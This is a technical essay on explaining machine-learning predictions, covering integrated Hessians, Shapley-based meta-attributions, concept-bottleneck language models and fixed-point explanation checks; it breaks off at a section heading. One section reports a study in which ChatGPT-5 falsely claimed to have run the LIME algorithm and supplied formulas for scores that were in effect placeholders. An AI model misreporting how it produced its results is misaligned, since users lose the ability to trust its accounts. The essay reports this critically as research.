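*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) draws on a distinction from the theory of knowledge. Internalists require people to be able to state their reasons for a belief. Externalists also accept beliefs that come from a reliable process, even if nobody can fully explain how it works. For example, most people who trust a thermometer can't fully explain how it works.

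Oh applies the externalist view to post-hoc methods, following the philosopher Juan Durán. Durán looks for signs of reliability in an algorithm's technical quality, experts' use and assessment of it, and its acceptance by scientific communities. On this view, an approximate explanation is acceptable if researchers acknowledge its limits and test its implications.

This contradicts premise 4, because a record of reliability takes the place of a further explanation. It also casts doubt on premise 1. If a good record is enough to trust an explainer that nobody fully understands, it should be enough to trust the original model too, without an explanation. People may still want an explanation to contest a decision or learn about the world.

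Oh is mainly concerned with learning about the world, and limits the defence to models that scientists train on labelled data to study natural phenomena. Suppose a model predicts a disease, an attribution gives a high score to one gene, and a laboratory then finds that switching off the gene prevents the disease in mice. The experiment is good evidence about the gene, but it doesn't show that the attribution was right about the model. The model may have ignored the gene, since a wrong attribution can lead to a true hypothesis by luck. Oh also assumes from the start that properly validated post-hoc methods can provide testable insights that advance science, which is close to the claim the paper defends.

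The record of how often attribution methods are right is mixed, as the experiments with planted signals showed. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. Explanations that nobody acts on or checks add nothing to this record.

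### Doing without a separate explainer

Süzen proposes giving up secondary models, even linear regression, and querying the original model directly. For example, one can vary a loan applicant's income over a range, hold her other details fixed and plot the model's output. The resulting individual conditional expectation curve might show that the model would have approved the loan if she had earned 10,000 more. Every point on the curve is an output of the model itself, so there is no approximation to check.

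This stops the regress, but the resulting claim is narrower than people usually want because the curve describes only one applicant and one changing feature. Some of its points may also combine an income and an occupation that never occur together.

Babic and Cohen prefer models that people can read from the start, such as linear regressions and shallow decision trees, even though these are sometimes less accurate. In a linear model, each feature's contribution is known exactly, but readers can still misunderstand it, as with the feature that only cancels noise.

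Linear models and small trees can't replace a language model, but researchers can build some readable structure into one. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model they trained at the company Guide Labs. They object that post-hoc tools are used on models that were never trained so that the explanations would show validly how they compute, so they made explanation part of the training. They compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from tags on millions of documents, then used a program to label over a trillion tokens of text with those concepts.

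Just before its final layer, Steerling-8B represents its internal state as a sum of named concepts and a remainder without names. The final layer is linear, so the score of each candidate word divides exactly in the same way:

score of a word = contributions of the named concepts + contribution of the remainder

For example, if a word has a score of 5, the concept "medicine" might contribute 3, other named concepts 1, and the remainder 1. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a concept and see how the output changes.

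Steerling-8B's training also helps with the choice of baseline. The model was trained to fill in masked words, so it already processes a mask as a position with no information. An ordinary model may never have been trained on the zeros that researchers use to represent an absent word.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power, and found that the module imposed a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10% of those of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The module accounts for 4% of its parameters, and the researchers project that this share would fall below 1% in the largest models. These results are good evidence against the common assumption that the penalty for readable structure must grow with model size.

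The exact sum leaves two questions open. One is what activated "medicine", since the layers below are as opaque as those of any other language model. This is like the question about the Moon's two periods, in that the concept's contribution helps explain the output even if nobody can answer the question. The other is whether the direction labelled "medicine" represents medicine. If the label is wrong, the explanation is false even though the arithmetic is exact. Madsen and colleagues measure how well the concepts match their labels and report that the match improves with scale, so here too the justification for trusting the explanation comes from testing.

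### Asking the model to explain itself

A language model can also explain its own answer, which takes almost no extra work and seems to remove the need for a separate explainer. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on the task of deciding whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten datasets. Each model gave its decision, a score for every feature and a changed version of the records that should reverse the decision.

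Faithfulness was measured by removing between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the highest-scoring, and recording how accurate the model's decisions still were. The measure is the area under the resulting accuracy curve, so a low value means that accuracy fell quickly and the high-scoring features mattered.

| | Self-explanations | Post-hoc methods |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
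| Faithfulness, single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Share of changes to whole fields that reversed the decision | 0.63 to 0.81 | 0.82 to 1 |

The post-hoc methods have an advantage because they find their answers by altering the records and running the model, as the tests do. One of them, CERTA, copies values from another record until the decision flips, so its perfect result for reversing decisions is unsurprising. But the self-explanations did badly even without this comparison, since between 19% and 37% of the changes to whole fields that the models proposed failed to reverse the models' own decisions.

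The prompt also affected the feature scores. Teofili and colleagues used three prompts: a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and a request with ten worked examples. The rank correlation between scores from different prompts was often between 0 and 0.5 for Claude and Llama, and averaged about 0.6 for ChatGPT-5.

Claude's self-explanations also scored much worse when its decision was wrong, unless the prompt included examples. Teofili and colleagues suggest that models may be rationalizing in these cases, but the measure makes this hard to judge. If accuracy means agreement with the true labels, removing the features behind a wrong decision can correct it and raise accuracy, which counts against an explanation that correctly identified those features.

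They then asked each model to explain its explanation by describing how it had arrived at its scores, and collected 20 answers per model. Claude's answers described a rule of thumb that compared the records field by field, and said it had not run the full LIME algorithm. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME and supplied the formulas, but several of its answers called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Llama's answers named a different procedure from one record to the next. None of the models had run a formal method, which for LIME would have meant classifying many altered copies of the records.

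Teofili and colleagues conclude that this inability is a root cause of the poor self-explanations. The models' answers don't establish that. A rule of thumb could still pick out the right features, and a model's account of its own procedure is no more trustworthy than its account of its decision, so Claude's modest description may be as inaccurate as ChatGPT-5's formulas. The further explanation produced more text to check but no new evidence about the original scores.

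Self-explanations can still save work if people treat them as guesses. Post-hoc methods take a lot of computation for language models because every altered record requires another run. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method, Ellmer, collects the features that a model ranks highest under the three prompts, keeps those that come up most often, and tests only these with a post-hoc method. With CERTA as the post-hoc method, Ellmer's faithfulness was within 0.01 of CERTA's on average. The paper reports a saving of up to a factor of ten in its abstract and of ten to a hundred in its results. Ellmer can miss important features, however, because it never tests those that the model doesn't mention under any of the prompts.

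## Attributing an attribution to its inputs

When Teofili and colleagues asked language models how they had arrived at their feature scores, the models produced more text but no new evidence. When a mathematical method produces the scores, anyone can calculate how it arrived at them. Each feature's score is a function of the input, so an attribution method can divide it among the features just as it divides the model's output. The result is a table of how much each feature contributed to each feature's score.

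### Applying integrated gradients to its own scores

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, did this with integrated gradients. If the model is smooth, the score φᵢ(x) is a smooth function of x, so integrated gradients can take φᵢ in place of the model. They named the method integrated Hessians, after the matrix of second derivatives. For two different features i and j, its entry is

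Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ evaluated at x′ + αβ(x − x′), dα dβ

When i and j are the same feature, there is an additional term with the first derivative.

For f(x) = x₁ + x₁·x₂², the function from the first section, the integrated gradients scores at any input are

φ₁ = x₁ + x₁·x₂²/3 and φ₂ = 2·x₁·x₂²/3

At (2, 3) these are 8 and 12, as before. To divide the 8, one applies integrated gradients to φ₁ along the same line of points (2α, 3α):

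- The slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂²/3 = 1 + 3α², whose average is 2, and 2 · 2 = 4.
- The slope in x₂ is 2·x₁·x₂/3 = 4α², whose average is 4/3, and 3 · 4/3 = 4.

So x₁'s score of 8 consists of 4 from x₁ and 4 from x₂. The same steps divide x₂'s score of 12 into 4 from x₁ and 8 from x₂. The four entries add up to the output of 20.

Janizek and colleagues illustrate what the second level can add, using a network whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on. The function x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ behaves this way. With both switches on, its output is 0, and integrated gradients gives each switch a score of 0, as it would if both were off. Integrated Hessians splits each zero into 0.5 from the switch itself and −0.5 from the other switch. The scores are zero because these two effects cancel, which the first-order attribution doesn't show.

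The method can't be applied directly to many common networks. Their units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, so the network is made of flat pieces and its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. For example, if x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. The output comes entirely from the interaction between the inputs, but the formula above would miss it. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace the kink in each unit with a smooth curve before calculating the table. This requires no retraining and changes the outputs very little, but the table describes a slightly different network from the one in use.

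To test the method, they simulated data in which the outcome was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions among ten features. They removed the interactions that each method ranked highest, retrained the network, and measured how fast its error grew. They report in the main text that integrated Hessians did better than every rival on all five kinds of interaction, but in a caption they make an exception for the Shapley interaction index, an older game-theory measure that takes far longer to compute. They estimated that even an approximate version of the index would take 1,000 hours for 1,000 inputs with 500 features each.

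"Explaining Explanations: Axiomatic Feature Interactions for Deep Networks" compares two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a language model, correctly rated it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler network rated it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Integrated Hessians found a positive interaction between "not" and "bad" in DistilBERT, but mostly negative interactions in the simpler network, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". These interactions, which a list of one score per word couldn't show, plausibly explain why only DistilBERT handled the negation correctly.

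### Interactions counted as individual effects

Janizek and colleagues call Γᵢᵢ the main effect of feature i, meaning the feature's score minus its interactions with all other features. In the worked example, the main effect of x₂ is 8, even though x₂ has no effect on its own because the output is zero whenever x₁ is zero.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain where the 8 comes from. They define a pure interaction of a set of features as a function that depends on exactly those features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. For a given baseline, they prove that every function divides into pure interactions in exactly one way. For two features, the size of the interaction is

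f(both) − f(x₁ only) − f(x₂ only) + f(neither) = 20 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 18

Integrated Hessians assigns only 8 of these 18 units to the pair. It assigns 2 to x₁'s main effect and 8 to x₂'s. For a product of powers x₁ᵃ·x₂ᵇ, the main effects receive shares of a²/(a + b)² and b²/(a + b)², and the pair receives the rest. Here a = 1 and b = 2, so the main effects receive 1/9 and 4/9, and the pair receives 4/9.

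The same thing happens with other serial methods, which explain their own output. Applying the Shapley value to itself gives entries of 6.5 and 4.5 for x₁'s score and 4.5 and 4.5 for x₂'s, so half of the interaction ends up in the main effects. The idea is older than explainable AI. In 2001, the game theorists Kjell Hausken and Matthias Mohr proposed an equivalent table to describe what each player in a game is worth to each other player.

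Whether this is a mistake depends on which of two readings offered by Janizek and colleagues one applies to the table. In the first, an entry measures how much one feature's value accounts for another feature's score. The 8 is then defensible, because x₂'s score grows from 0 to 12 as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (2, 3), and x₂'s own change accounts for 8 of that growth. In the second, the table is supposed to separate main effects from interactions, and here it clearly doesn't. Someone who relied on this reading would wrongly expect x₂ to contribute 8 even if x₁ were absent.

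Lundstrom and Razaviyayn propose two repairs. One assigns every effect of a single feature or pair to that feature or pair, and uses integrated Hessians only for interactions among three or more features. The other, Sum of Powers, distributes these larger interactions to pairs only. Both methods give 2 to x₁, nothing to x₂ and 18 to the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think a single best method is unlikely to exist, because different sets of reasonable axioms lead to different methods.

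### The metagame

*Attributions All the Way Down?*, a May 2026 preprint by Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli, extends the repair to any attribution method. They later revised it and retitled it *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, the title the first section uses when it takes its worked example from the paper.

Serial methods vary both features at once, and this is what mixes the individual effects with the interactions. To measure how much x₂ adds to x₁'s score, Baniecki and colleagues instead keep x₁ at its actual value and vary only which other features are present. They treat this as a game, the metagame. The players are all the features except i, and the value of a group of players is the score that i receives when only i and that group are present. The influence of j on i's score, called a meta-attribution, is j's Shapley value in this game:

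φⱼ→ᵢ = Σ [ 1 / ((d − 1) · C(d − 2, |S|)) ] · [ φᵢ(S ∪ {i, j}) − φᵢ(S ∪ {i}) ]

The sum runs over every set S that contains neither i nor j. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and φᵢ(S) is the score of i when all features outside S are at their baseline. The first bracket weights the sets as in the ordinary Shapley value, and the second is the change in i's score when j is added. The part of the score due to i alone is φᵢ({i}), its score when every other feature is at its baseline.

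With two features, there is only one order to consider. For integrated gradients in the worked example:

- With x₂ absent, the input is (2, 0), and x₁ scores 2. This is x₁'s individual effect.
- With x₂ present, x₁ scores 8, so x₂'s influence on x₁'s score is 8 − 2 = 6.
- With x₁ absent, the input is (0, 3), and x₂ scores 0, so it has no individual effect.
- With x₁ present, x₂ scores 12, so x₁'s influence on x₂'s score is 12.

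The other methods follow the same steps with their own scores.

| Method | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | x₂'s influence on x₁'s score | x₁'s influence on x₂'s score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 20 |
| Serial Shapley | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20 |
| Meta-integrated-gradients | 2 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 20 |
| Meta-Shapley | 2 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 20 |
| Meta-gradient-times-input | 2 | 0 | 18 | 36 | 56 |

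All three metagame versions give the correct individual effects of 2 and 0, and differ only in how much of the interaction they assign to each feature.

Baniecki and colleagues found the same contrast in a small trained network, with 760 parameters, that adds and subtracts whole numbers. A minus sign should affect the output only in combination with the number that follows it, but integrated Hessians gave it an individual effect. With AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, the minus sign scored −1.61, and the influence of the next number on that score was −1.62, so the metagame correctly left the sign with almost no score of its own.

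### Why the parts always add up

Baniecki and colleagues prove that the individual effect of a feature and the influences of all the others add up to exactly the score under explanation:

φᵢ(x) = φᵢ→ᵢ + Σ φⱼ→ᵢ, summed over all j other than i

To prove this, we start with only feature i present, where its score is φᵢ→ᵢ, then add the other features one at a time and record how much i's score changes at each step. Once all of them are present, i has its full score, so the changes add up to the full score minus φᵢ→ᵢ. This sum is the same for every order, so the meta-attributions, which are the changes averaged over all orders, also add up to it.

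They also prove that when the underlying attribution is the Shapley value, the metagame agrees with the established Shapley-Taylor interaction index, which keeps the individual effects separate and divides each larger interaction equally among the pairs it contains. Suppose s features have a pure interaction worth m. The Shapley value gives each feature m/s, but only when the others are all present. The metagame divides this m/s equally among the s − 1 others, so each of them has an influence of m/(s(s − 1)) on that feature. The influences of two features on each other then add up to 2m/(s(s − 1)), which is m divided by the number of pairs. For integrated gradients, the two influences also add up to an existing measure, Sum of Powers.

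This derivation also shows that Meta-Shapley influences are always equal in both directions. For the Shapley value, the directions add no information beyond the Shapley-Taylor index, although Baniecki and colleagues present them as the main novelty of the metagame.

For integrated gradients, the influence from x₁ to x₂ differs from the influence from x₂ to x₁. When two features have a pure interaction and no others are involved, the influence of the first on the second is the share of the interaction that the method attributes to the second. The influence of 12 from x₁ to x₂ is therefore x₂'s share, and it doesn't mean that x₁ acts on x₂. Integrated gradients attributes twice as much to x₂ as to x₁ because x₂ is squared.

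Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider a more extreme case, x₁¹⁰⁰·x₂, with both features equal to 2 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credits x₁ with 100/101 of the output. They find this much fairer than the Shapley value's equal division, although the output falls to zero if either feature is missing. In the metagame, x₂ would have a hundred times as much influence on x₁'s score as x₁ has on x₂'s. Readers could easily conclude that x₂ is the dominant feature, but this ratio reflects the credit given to x₁.

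### Matching words to photographs

Baniecki and colleagues tested the metagame on vision-language encoders such as CLIP, which score how well a text matches an image. An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of the image matter for the match with the whole text. The metagame produces a separate heatmap for each word by removing words from the text and recording how the ordinary heatmap changes.

The test used grids of four photographs, such as a fish, a koala, a balloon and a laptop, with texts that named one to four of the objects. A score of 1 means the method links every word to the right photograph. The results for CLIP are averages over ten different grids of objects, with 50 sets of images each.

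| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Meta-attention | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Meta-MaskCLIP | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Meta-Grad-ECLIP | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

The first-order methods drop to 0.25 with four objects, which is chance, because they have only one heatmap for the whole text. However good that heatmap is, it can't show which word belongs to which photograph. Methods that also score pairs are a fairer comparison. *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, FIxLIP, together with this test. FIxLIP runs the encoder on many masked versions of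 the image and text, then fits a formula with a score for each token and each pair of tokens. It scored 0.79 with four objects and takes orders of magnitude longer than the metagame. Another method, exCLIP, builds on integrated Hessians. With four objects, it scored 0.48 and 0.46 on two versions of another encoder, SigLIP-2, compared with 0.80 to 0.91 for the metagame methods.

The metagame doesn't always beat FIxLIP. On the smaller version of SigLIP-2, meta-attention scored 0.57 with one object and 0.82 with four, compared with 0.87 and 0.88 for FIxLIP. A metagame version of MaskCLIP scored higher than both, at 0.89 and 0.91. The metagame's performance therefore still depends on the underlying attribution, which users have to choose first.

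MaskCLIP's first-order heatmap for one object scored 0.30, close to chance, but the changes in that heatmap when words were removed scored 0.86. Probably the heatmap highlights the same patches for almost any text, and subtraction removes this shared background. A poor attribution can thus contain useful information that only a comparison reveals. Similarly, Cardozo and colleagues' classifier detected signs of a shortcut in heatmaps where people saw none. But this has limits, since Baniecki and colleagues left MaskCLIP out of their tests on the largest encoder because its heatmaps there were uninterpretable.

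The test measures whether the method finds the object that a word names, which a competent encoder should use. If CLIP confused lemons with pizzas, a faithful explanation would link the word "lemon" to the pizza and score lower. High scores are good evidence that the heatmaps help locate objects, but weaker evidence of faithfulness than the planted watermarks were, because nothing forced the encoder to rely on the right photograph.

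### Image generators and language models

The second application concerns FLUX.1, a model that generates images from text. An existing method called ConceptAttention makes a heatmap for each concept on a list, such as "cat" or "sofa". At every patch of the image, the concepts' values add up to 1, so a concept's heatmap depends on what else is on the list.

Suppose a patch shows a cat, and the raw values are 2 for "cat", 0 for "dog" and 2 for "kitten". With only "cat" and "dog" on the list, the score of "cat" is e²/(e² + e⁰) = 0.88. Adding "kitten" lowers it to 0.47, although the image is the same. In the metagame, "cat" has a score of 1 when it is alone on the list, and "kitten" lowers that score by about 0.46 and "dog" by about 0.08. Here the second-order scores reveal a peculiarity of the explainer that a user could otherwise mistake for a fact about the image generator.

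To make the heatmaps less dependent on the list, Baniecki and colleagues average each concept's score over all subsets of the list. In the example, "cat" then gets a score of 0.72. They tested how well the averaged heatmaps outlined objects that people had marked in two sets of photographs.

| Photographs and task | Measure | ConceptAttention | Metagame version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, one concept | Accuracy | 0.832 | 0.903 |
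| Pascal VOC, several concepts | Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.803 |
| Pascal VOC, several concepts | Overlap | 0.476 | 0.553 |
| MS COCO, one concept | Accuracy | 0.852 | 0.889 |
| MS COCO, several concepts | Accuracy | 0.572 | 0.706 |
| MS COCO, several concepts | Overlap | 0.350 | 0.390 |

The metagame version was better on every measure. For several concepts, overlap improved less than accuracy, because accuracy in this evaluation counts only pixels that belong to one of the objects. A heatmap that spills onto the background therefore lowers the overlap score but not the accuracy.

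The gains in finding objects are real, but they don't come from the meta-attributions defined above. The averaged score treats the concept as one of the players, so it is the main effect from the serial Shapley table. This effect mixes individual effects with interactions, which is useful because the aim is a heatmap that works in many contexts. The new version also averages the raw values over the network's layers before the concepts compete, while the original does so afterwards. Baniecki and colleagues made this change so that one run of the image generator would be enough for all subsets, and some of the gain may come from it.

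The metagame was applied to AttnLRP scores for Google's Gemma 3 language models on 21 prompts. One prompt asks whether a recipe with honey butter is suitable for a vegan. AttnLRP ranked "recipe", "vegan" and "butter" highest, and the metagame also showed that "honey" strongly influenced the score of "butter". Other strong influences only linked two halves of a word, such as "class" and "ify".

The researchers marked two to four pairs of words in each prompt that they expected to interact, and the metagame found these pairs more readily than AttnLRP did. To rank pairs with AttnLRP, they added the two words' scores together, so a pair with large scores of opposite signs ranked low. They chose this scoring deliberately because they expect first-order scores to fail on such pairs, but it makes the comparison less even. The marked pairs also reflect what people expect a model to use, which may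 differ from what it does use. Baniecki and colleagues describe this part as an illustration with a few prompts and say that a rigorous comparison would need tests of faithfulness.

### Correct parts of a wrong score

The sum rule can't check the original attribution, because its proof assumes nothing about how the scores were produced. For gradient times input, x₁'s score of 20 splits into 2 and 18, and x₂'s score of 36 splits into 0 and 36. The metagame's parts add up exactly to each score, even though the two scores together exceed the model's output of 20 by 36.

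Arbitrary scores also pass. If a program gives every feature a score of 5 whatever the input, each feature has an individual effect of 5 and no influence on any other feature's score. The resulting table is tidy but contains no information about the model.

The table can help to locate an error once the right answer is known from another source. Four runs of the model, one for each set of features, show that the interaction is worth 18. Meta-gradient-times-input assigns it 18 + 36 = 54 units, three times the correct amount, but gets the individual effects right. This shows a developer that the method overcounts products. Without the four runs, the developer couldn't have known from the table that the scores were wrong.

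For a complete attribution, the second level adds claims that people can check. The Shapley scores of 11 and 9 could come from two features that contribute independently, and blanking out x₁ would then leave an output of 9. The Meta-Shapley table rules this out because it gives x₂ no individual effect, so the output without x₁ should be 0. Running the model once at (0, 3) confirms this. Similarly, a loan applicant could benefit from knowing that her savings count only if she also has a steady job.

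Anything the first level leaves out is also missing from the second. In the earlier example of a bank that compares Anna only with members of her own group, the group feature is at its baseline, so it gets no score and doesn't affect the score for savings. The table would therefore omit the penalty for her group, just as the original explanation did. Janizek and colleagues expect that people could manipulate integrated Hessians much as they can manipulate first-order methods, and suggest leaving the explanation to impartial auditors when a lender has something to hide.

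### Masking and cost

Calculating a meta-attribution requires running the attribution method on inputs with features missing. The individual effect is calculated from an input with only one feature left, which is the most extreme case. The influences also depend on heavily masked inputs, because the Shapley value gives sets of every size the same total weight, so adding a feature to an almost empty input counts as much as adding it to an almost complete one. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues point out that heavily masked images become unrecognisable and heavily masked captions ambiguous, so the encoder has to process inputs unlike those it was trained on.

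FIxLIP deals with this by letting users set the probability that each token stays, and a probability above one half favours lightly masked inputs. The metagame has no such setting, so the attribution method must explain all the masked versions well, in addition to the original input. The small arithmetic network was an easy case because its designers had trained it to recognise a mask token.

Baniecki and colleagues assume in their theory that a baseline replaces the missing features, and acknowledge that a different way of removing features defines a different game. In the test with photographs, it made little difference whether they deleted words, hid them from the attention mechanism or replaced them with a filler, and no score changed by more than 0.05. They didn't compare ways of removing parts of the image, because the metagame in that test removes only words.

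Computation depends mainly on the number of players. Baniecki and colleagues calculate Shapley values exactly for fewer than 20 players, which takes about half a million masked inputs when there are 19. This is feasible for short captions, and it takes only seconds for image concepts because the program reuses stored values. For language model prompts, they sample 32 masked versions for every token but one, or 1,568 for a 50-token prompt.

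Methods based on second derivatives have a different problem, because they need a table with an entry for every pair of features. For a typical photograph, that is about 10 billion entries, according to *SmoothHess* (2023), which introduces a smoothed version of the Hessian.

People also have to read the results. Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues calculate that an image of 196 patches with a caption of 30 tokens has 25,425 pairs. The metagame could give two influences for each pair. Someone who wonders about a single score needs to look only at the influences on that score, but with 226 tokens in total there are still 225 of them. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order explanations demand more of the user. None of their experiments tested whether people understand a model better with meta-attributions than without them.

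### Whether a third level would help

Janizek and colleagues mention that integrated gradients could in principle be applied to its own output any number of times. By Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's formula, this reduces the mixing of effects. In the worked example, 10 of the 18 units of interaction end up in the main effects at the second level, 6 at the third, 3.8 at the fourth and 0.3 at the tenth. However, the table for two features has 1,024 entries at the tenth level.

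In an appendix, Baniecki and colleagues describe a better way to explain an attribution, by measuring how two features jointly influence a third feature's score. For one image, they measured the effect that "hot" and "dog" have on each patch's score only in combination.

Two small functions show what this can add. Take three features that are all 1, with zeros as the baseline, and compare

f = x₁·x₂·x₃ and g = (x₁·x₂ + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₃)/3

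With all features present, f and g both equal 1. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value give every feature a score of 1/3 for both functions, and the metagame gives every feature an individual effect of 0 and an influence of 1/6 on each of the others. These results are the same for f and g, even though removing one feature lowers f to 0 and g only to 1/3. The results differ at the third level, where the joint influence of x₂ and x₃ on x₁'s score is 1/3 for f and 0 for g.

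Different functions of four features can likewise have identical tables at the third level, so one may need as many levels as there are features, which is where the series ends. For the Shapley value, the last level contains the same information as the model's outputs on all 2^d masked inputs, so anyone who can produce it could have listed those outputs instead. The tables become unreadable long before that, since 226 tokens already form about 1.9 million groups of three.

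Even the complete series can't show how a function behaves just beyond the input, which first-order attributions also fail to show in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. The functions x² and 3x − 2x² get the same score but behave in opposite ways there. Each has only one feature, so there are no interactions, and dividing the score again returns 1 at every level for both.

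## Applying an explainer repeatedly to its own output

The metagame divides up the scores, whereas La Malfa and colleagues turn the explanation into a new input. They keep the features that the explainer selected, blank out the rest, explain what remains, and repeat until nothing changes. They propose this as a sanity check, inspired by the regress of why-questions, and hold that an explanation that passes certifies a stable interaction between the model and the explainer.

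### The procedure on a small function

The procedure needs a rule for turning scores into a selection. Write ε(x) for a copy of the input x in which the selected features keep their values and all others are zero. Starting from the original input x₀, each step computes

xₖ = ε(xₖ₋₁)

A fixed point explanation is an input x* that the explainer returns unchanged, so that ε(x*) = x*. At every step one can also check a property of the model's output, usually whether the class is still correct. If the property holds at every step, La Malfa and colleagues say the certificate holds "up to infinity". Every step after the fixed point repeats the same input, so only the steps up to that point need checking. In one of their examples, a network classified a picture of clothing correctly at the start and at the fixed point but wrongly in between, so the picture gets no certificate.

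Take f(x) = x₁ + x₁·x₂² at (2, 3) again, and suppose the model accepts an applicant if the output exceeds 10. The selection rule keeps a feature if its score is more than half the sum of the scores.

| Step | Left by Shapley values | Output | Left by integrated gradients | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₁, x₂ | 20 | x₁, x₂ | 20 |
| 1 | x₁ | 2 | x₂ | 0 |
| 2 | x₁ | 2 | Nothing | 0 |
| 3 | x₁ | 2 | Nothing | 0 |

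Both sequences converge, and both lose the acceptance at the first step, even though each method calculated its scores correctly. The selection rule causes the loss because it can keep only one feature, and the output requires both.

With a threshold of one third, Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input all keep both features. All three reach a fixed point immediately and receive a certificate, although their scores differ and the gradient times input scores add up to far more than the output. The procedure tests only which features an explainer selects, so different scores that lead to the same selection get the same result.

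### Results for an image classifier

La Malfa and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) and small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR10). Its accuracy was 94%, 85% and 88%, respectively. The last column below gives the share of images that kept their class throughout.

| Images | Explainer | Features at the start | Features left | Steps | Class kept |
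|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIME | 1,024 | 20 | 3.3 | 15% |
| MNIST | SHAP | 1,024 | 133 | 9.7 | 30% |
| MNIST | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1,024 | 1,014 | 2.3 | 97% |
| FashionMNIST | LIME | 1,024 | 3 | 3.1 | 12% |
| FashionMNIST | SHAP | 1,024 | 72 | 14.9 | 22% |
| FashionMNIST | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1,024 | 686 | 4.0 | 67% |
| CIFAR10 | LIME | 150,528 | 45,158 | 7.0 | 36% |
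| CIFAR10 | SHAP | 150,528 | 19,065 | 10.0 | 52% |
| CIFAR10 | Layer-wise relevance propagation | 150,528 | 46,663 | 5.3 | 26% |

The 97% for layer-wise relevance propagation is the least impressive result in the table, because the method passed by removing only about 10 of 1,024 pixels. The digit images originally measured 28 by 28 pixels, and the researchers added a blank border of 240 pixels to fit the network. Even if the explainer kept every pixel of the original image, it must also have kept about 230 of the border pixels, so it did little to narrow down which pixels mattered.

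LIME went to the other extreme, keeping an average of only 20 pixels on MNIST. The standard deviation is 61, as it would be if nine in ten explanations ended up empty and the tenth kept a fifth of the picture. The network gives every empty picture the same class, which is right for roughly a tenth of the images because the ten classes are about equally common. Much of LIME's 15% and 12% may therefore be luck.

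On the first two datasets, the explainers that kept more pixels also preserved the class more often. CIFAR10 is more informative because the order reverses. SHAP kept the fewest values, about 13%, and preserved the class most often, while layer-wise relevance propagation kept 31% and did worst. This is some evidence that SHAP was better at selecting which values to keep. But SHAP took exactly 10 steps for every photograph, which looks more like a limit on the number of steps than like convergence. If so, some of its explanations would have kept shrinking with more steps.

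### Why convergence proves little

La Malfa and colleagues prove that a fixed point exists for any explainer that is monotonic, meaning that if one set of features contains another, the selection from the larger set contains the selection from the smaller one. Real explainers often aren't monotonic, since a feature that looked unimportant can move up the ranking once others are removed. They still converge if blanked-out features can't be restored. Each step then either removes something or changes nothing, so a picture of 1,024 pixels reaches a fixed point after at most 1,024 removals.

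The argument doesn't depend on the model or the quality of the scores. A program that always deletes the leftmost remaining pixel also converges, ending with an empty picture. A program that returns the whole input reaches its fixed point immediately and gets a certificate for every image the model classifies correctly.

According to another of their theorems, fixed point explanations have minimal cost, for instance the fewest features. This can only mean minimal among the explanations in the same sequence, because the second program, which returns everything, satisfies the theorem's assumptions and its fixed point is as large as possible.

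La Malfa and colleagues argue that a certificate also doesn't show that the discarded features were irrelevant. Suppose a model predicts high ice cream sales if either of two thermometers reads above 25 degrees, and both read 30. An explainer could keep only one thermometer, whichever it chose, and preserve the prediction at every step. The remaining features were enough for the prediction, but the discarded ones might have been enough too.

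A fixed point certificate guarantees less than "certificate" usually implies. It covers only the inputs in its sequence, on average between 2 and 15 in the table above. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023), for example, proves that explanations are stable for classifiers whose outputs can change only slowly as features are masked, and its proof covers masked inputs that nobody has run through the classifier.

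### What blanking out does to the network

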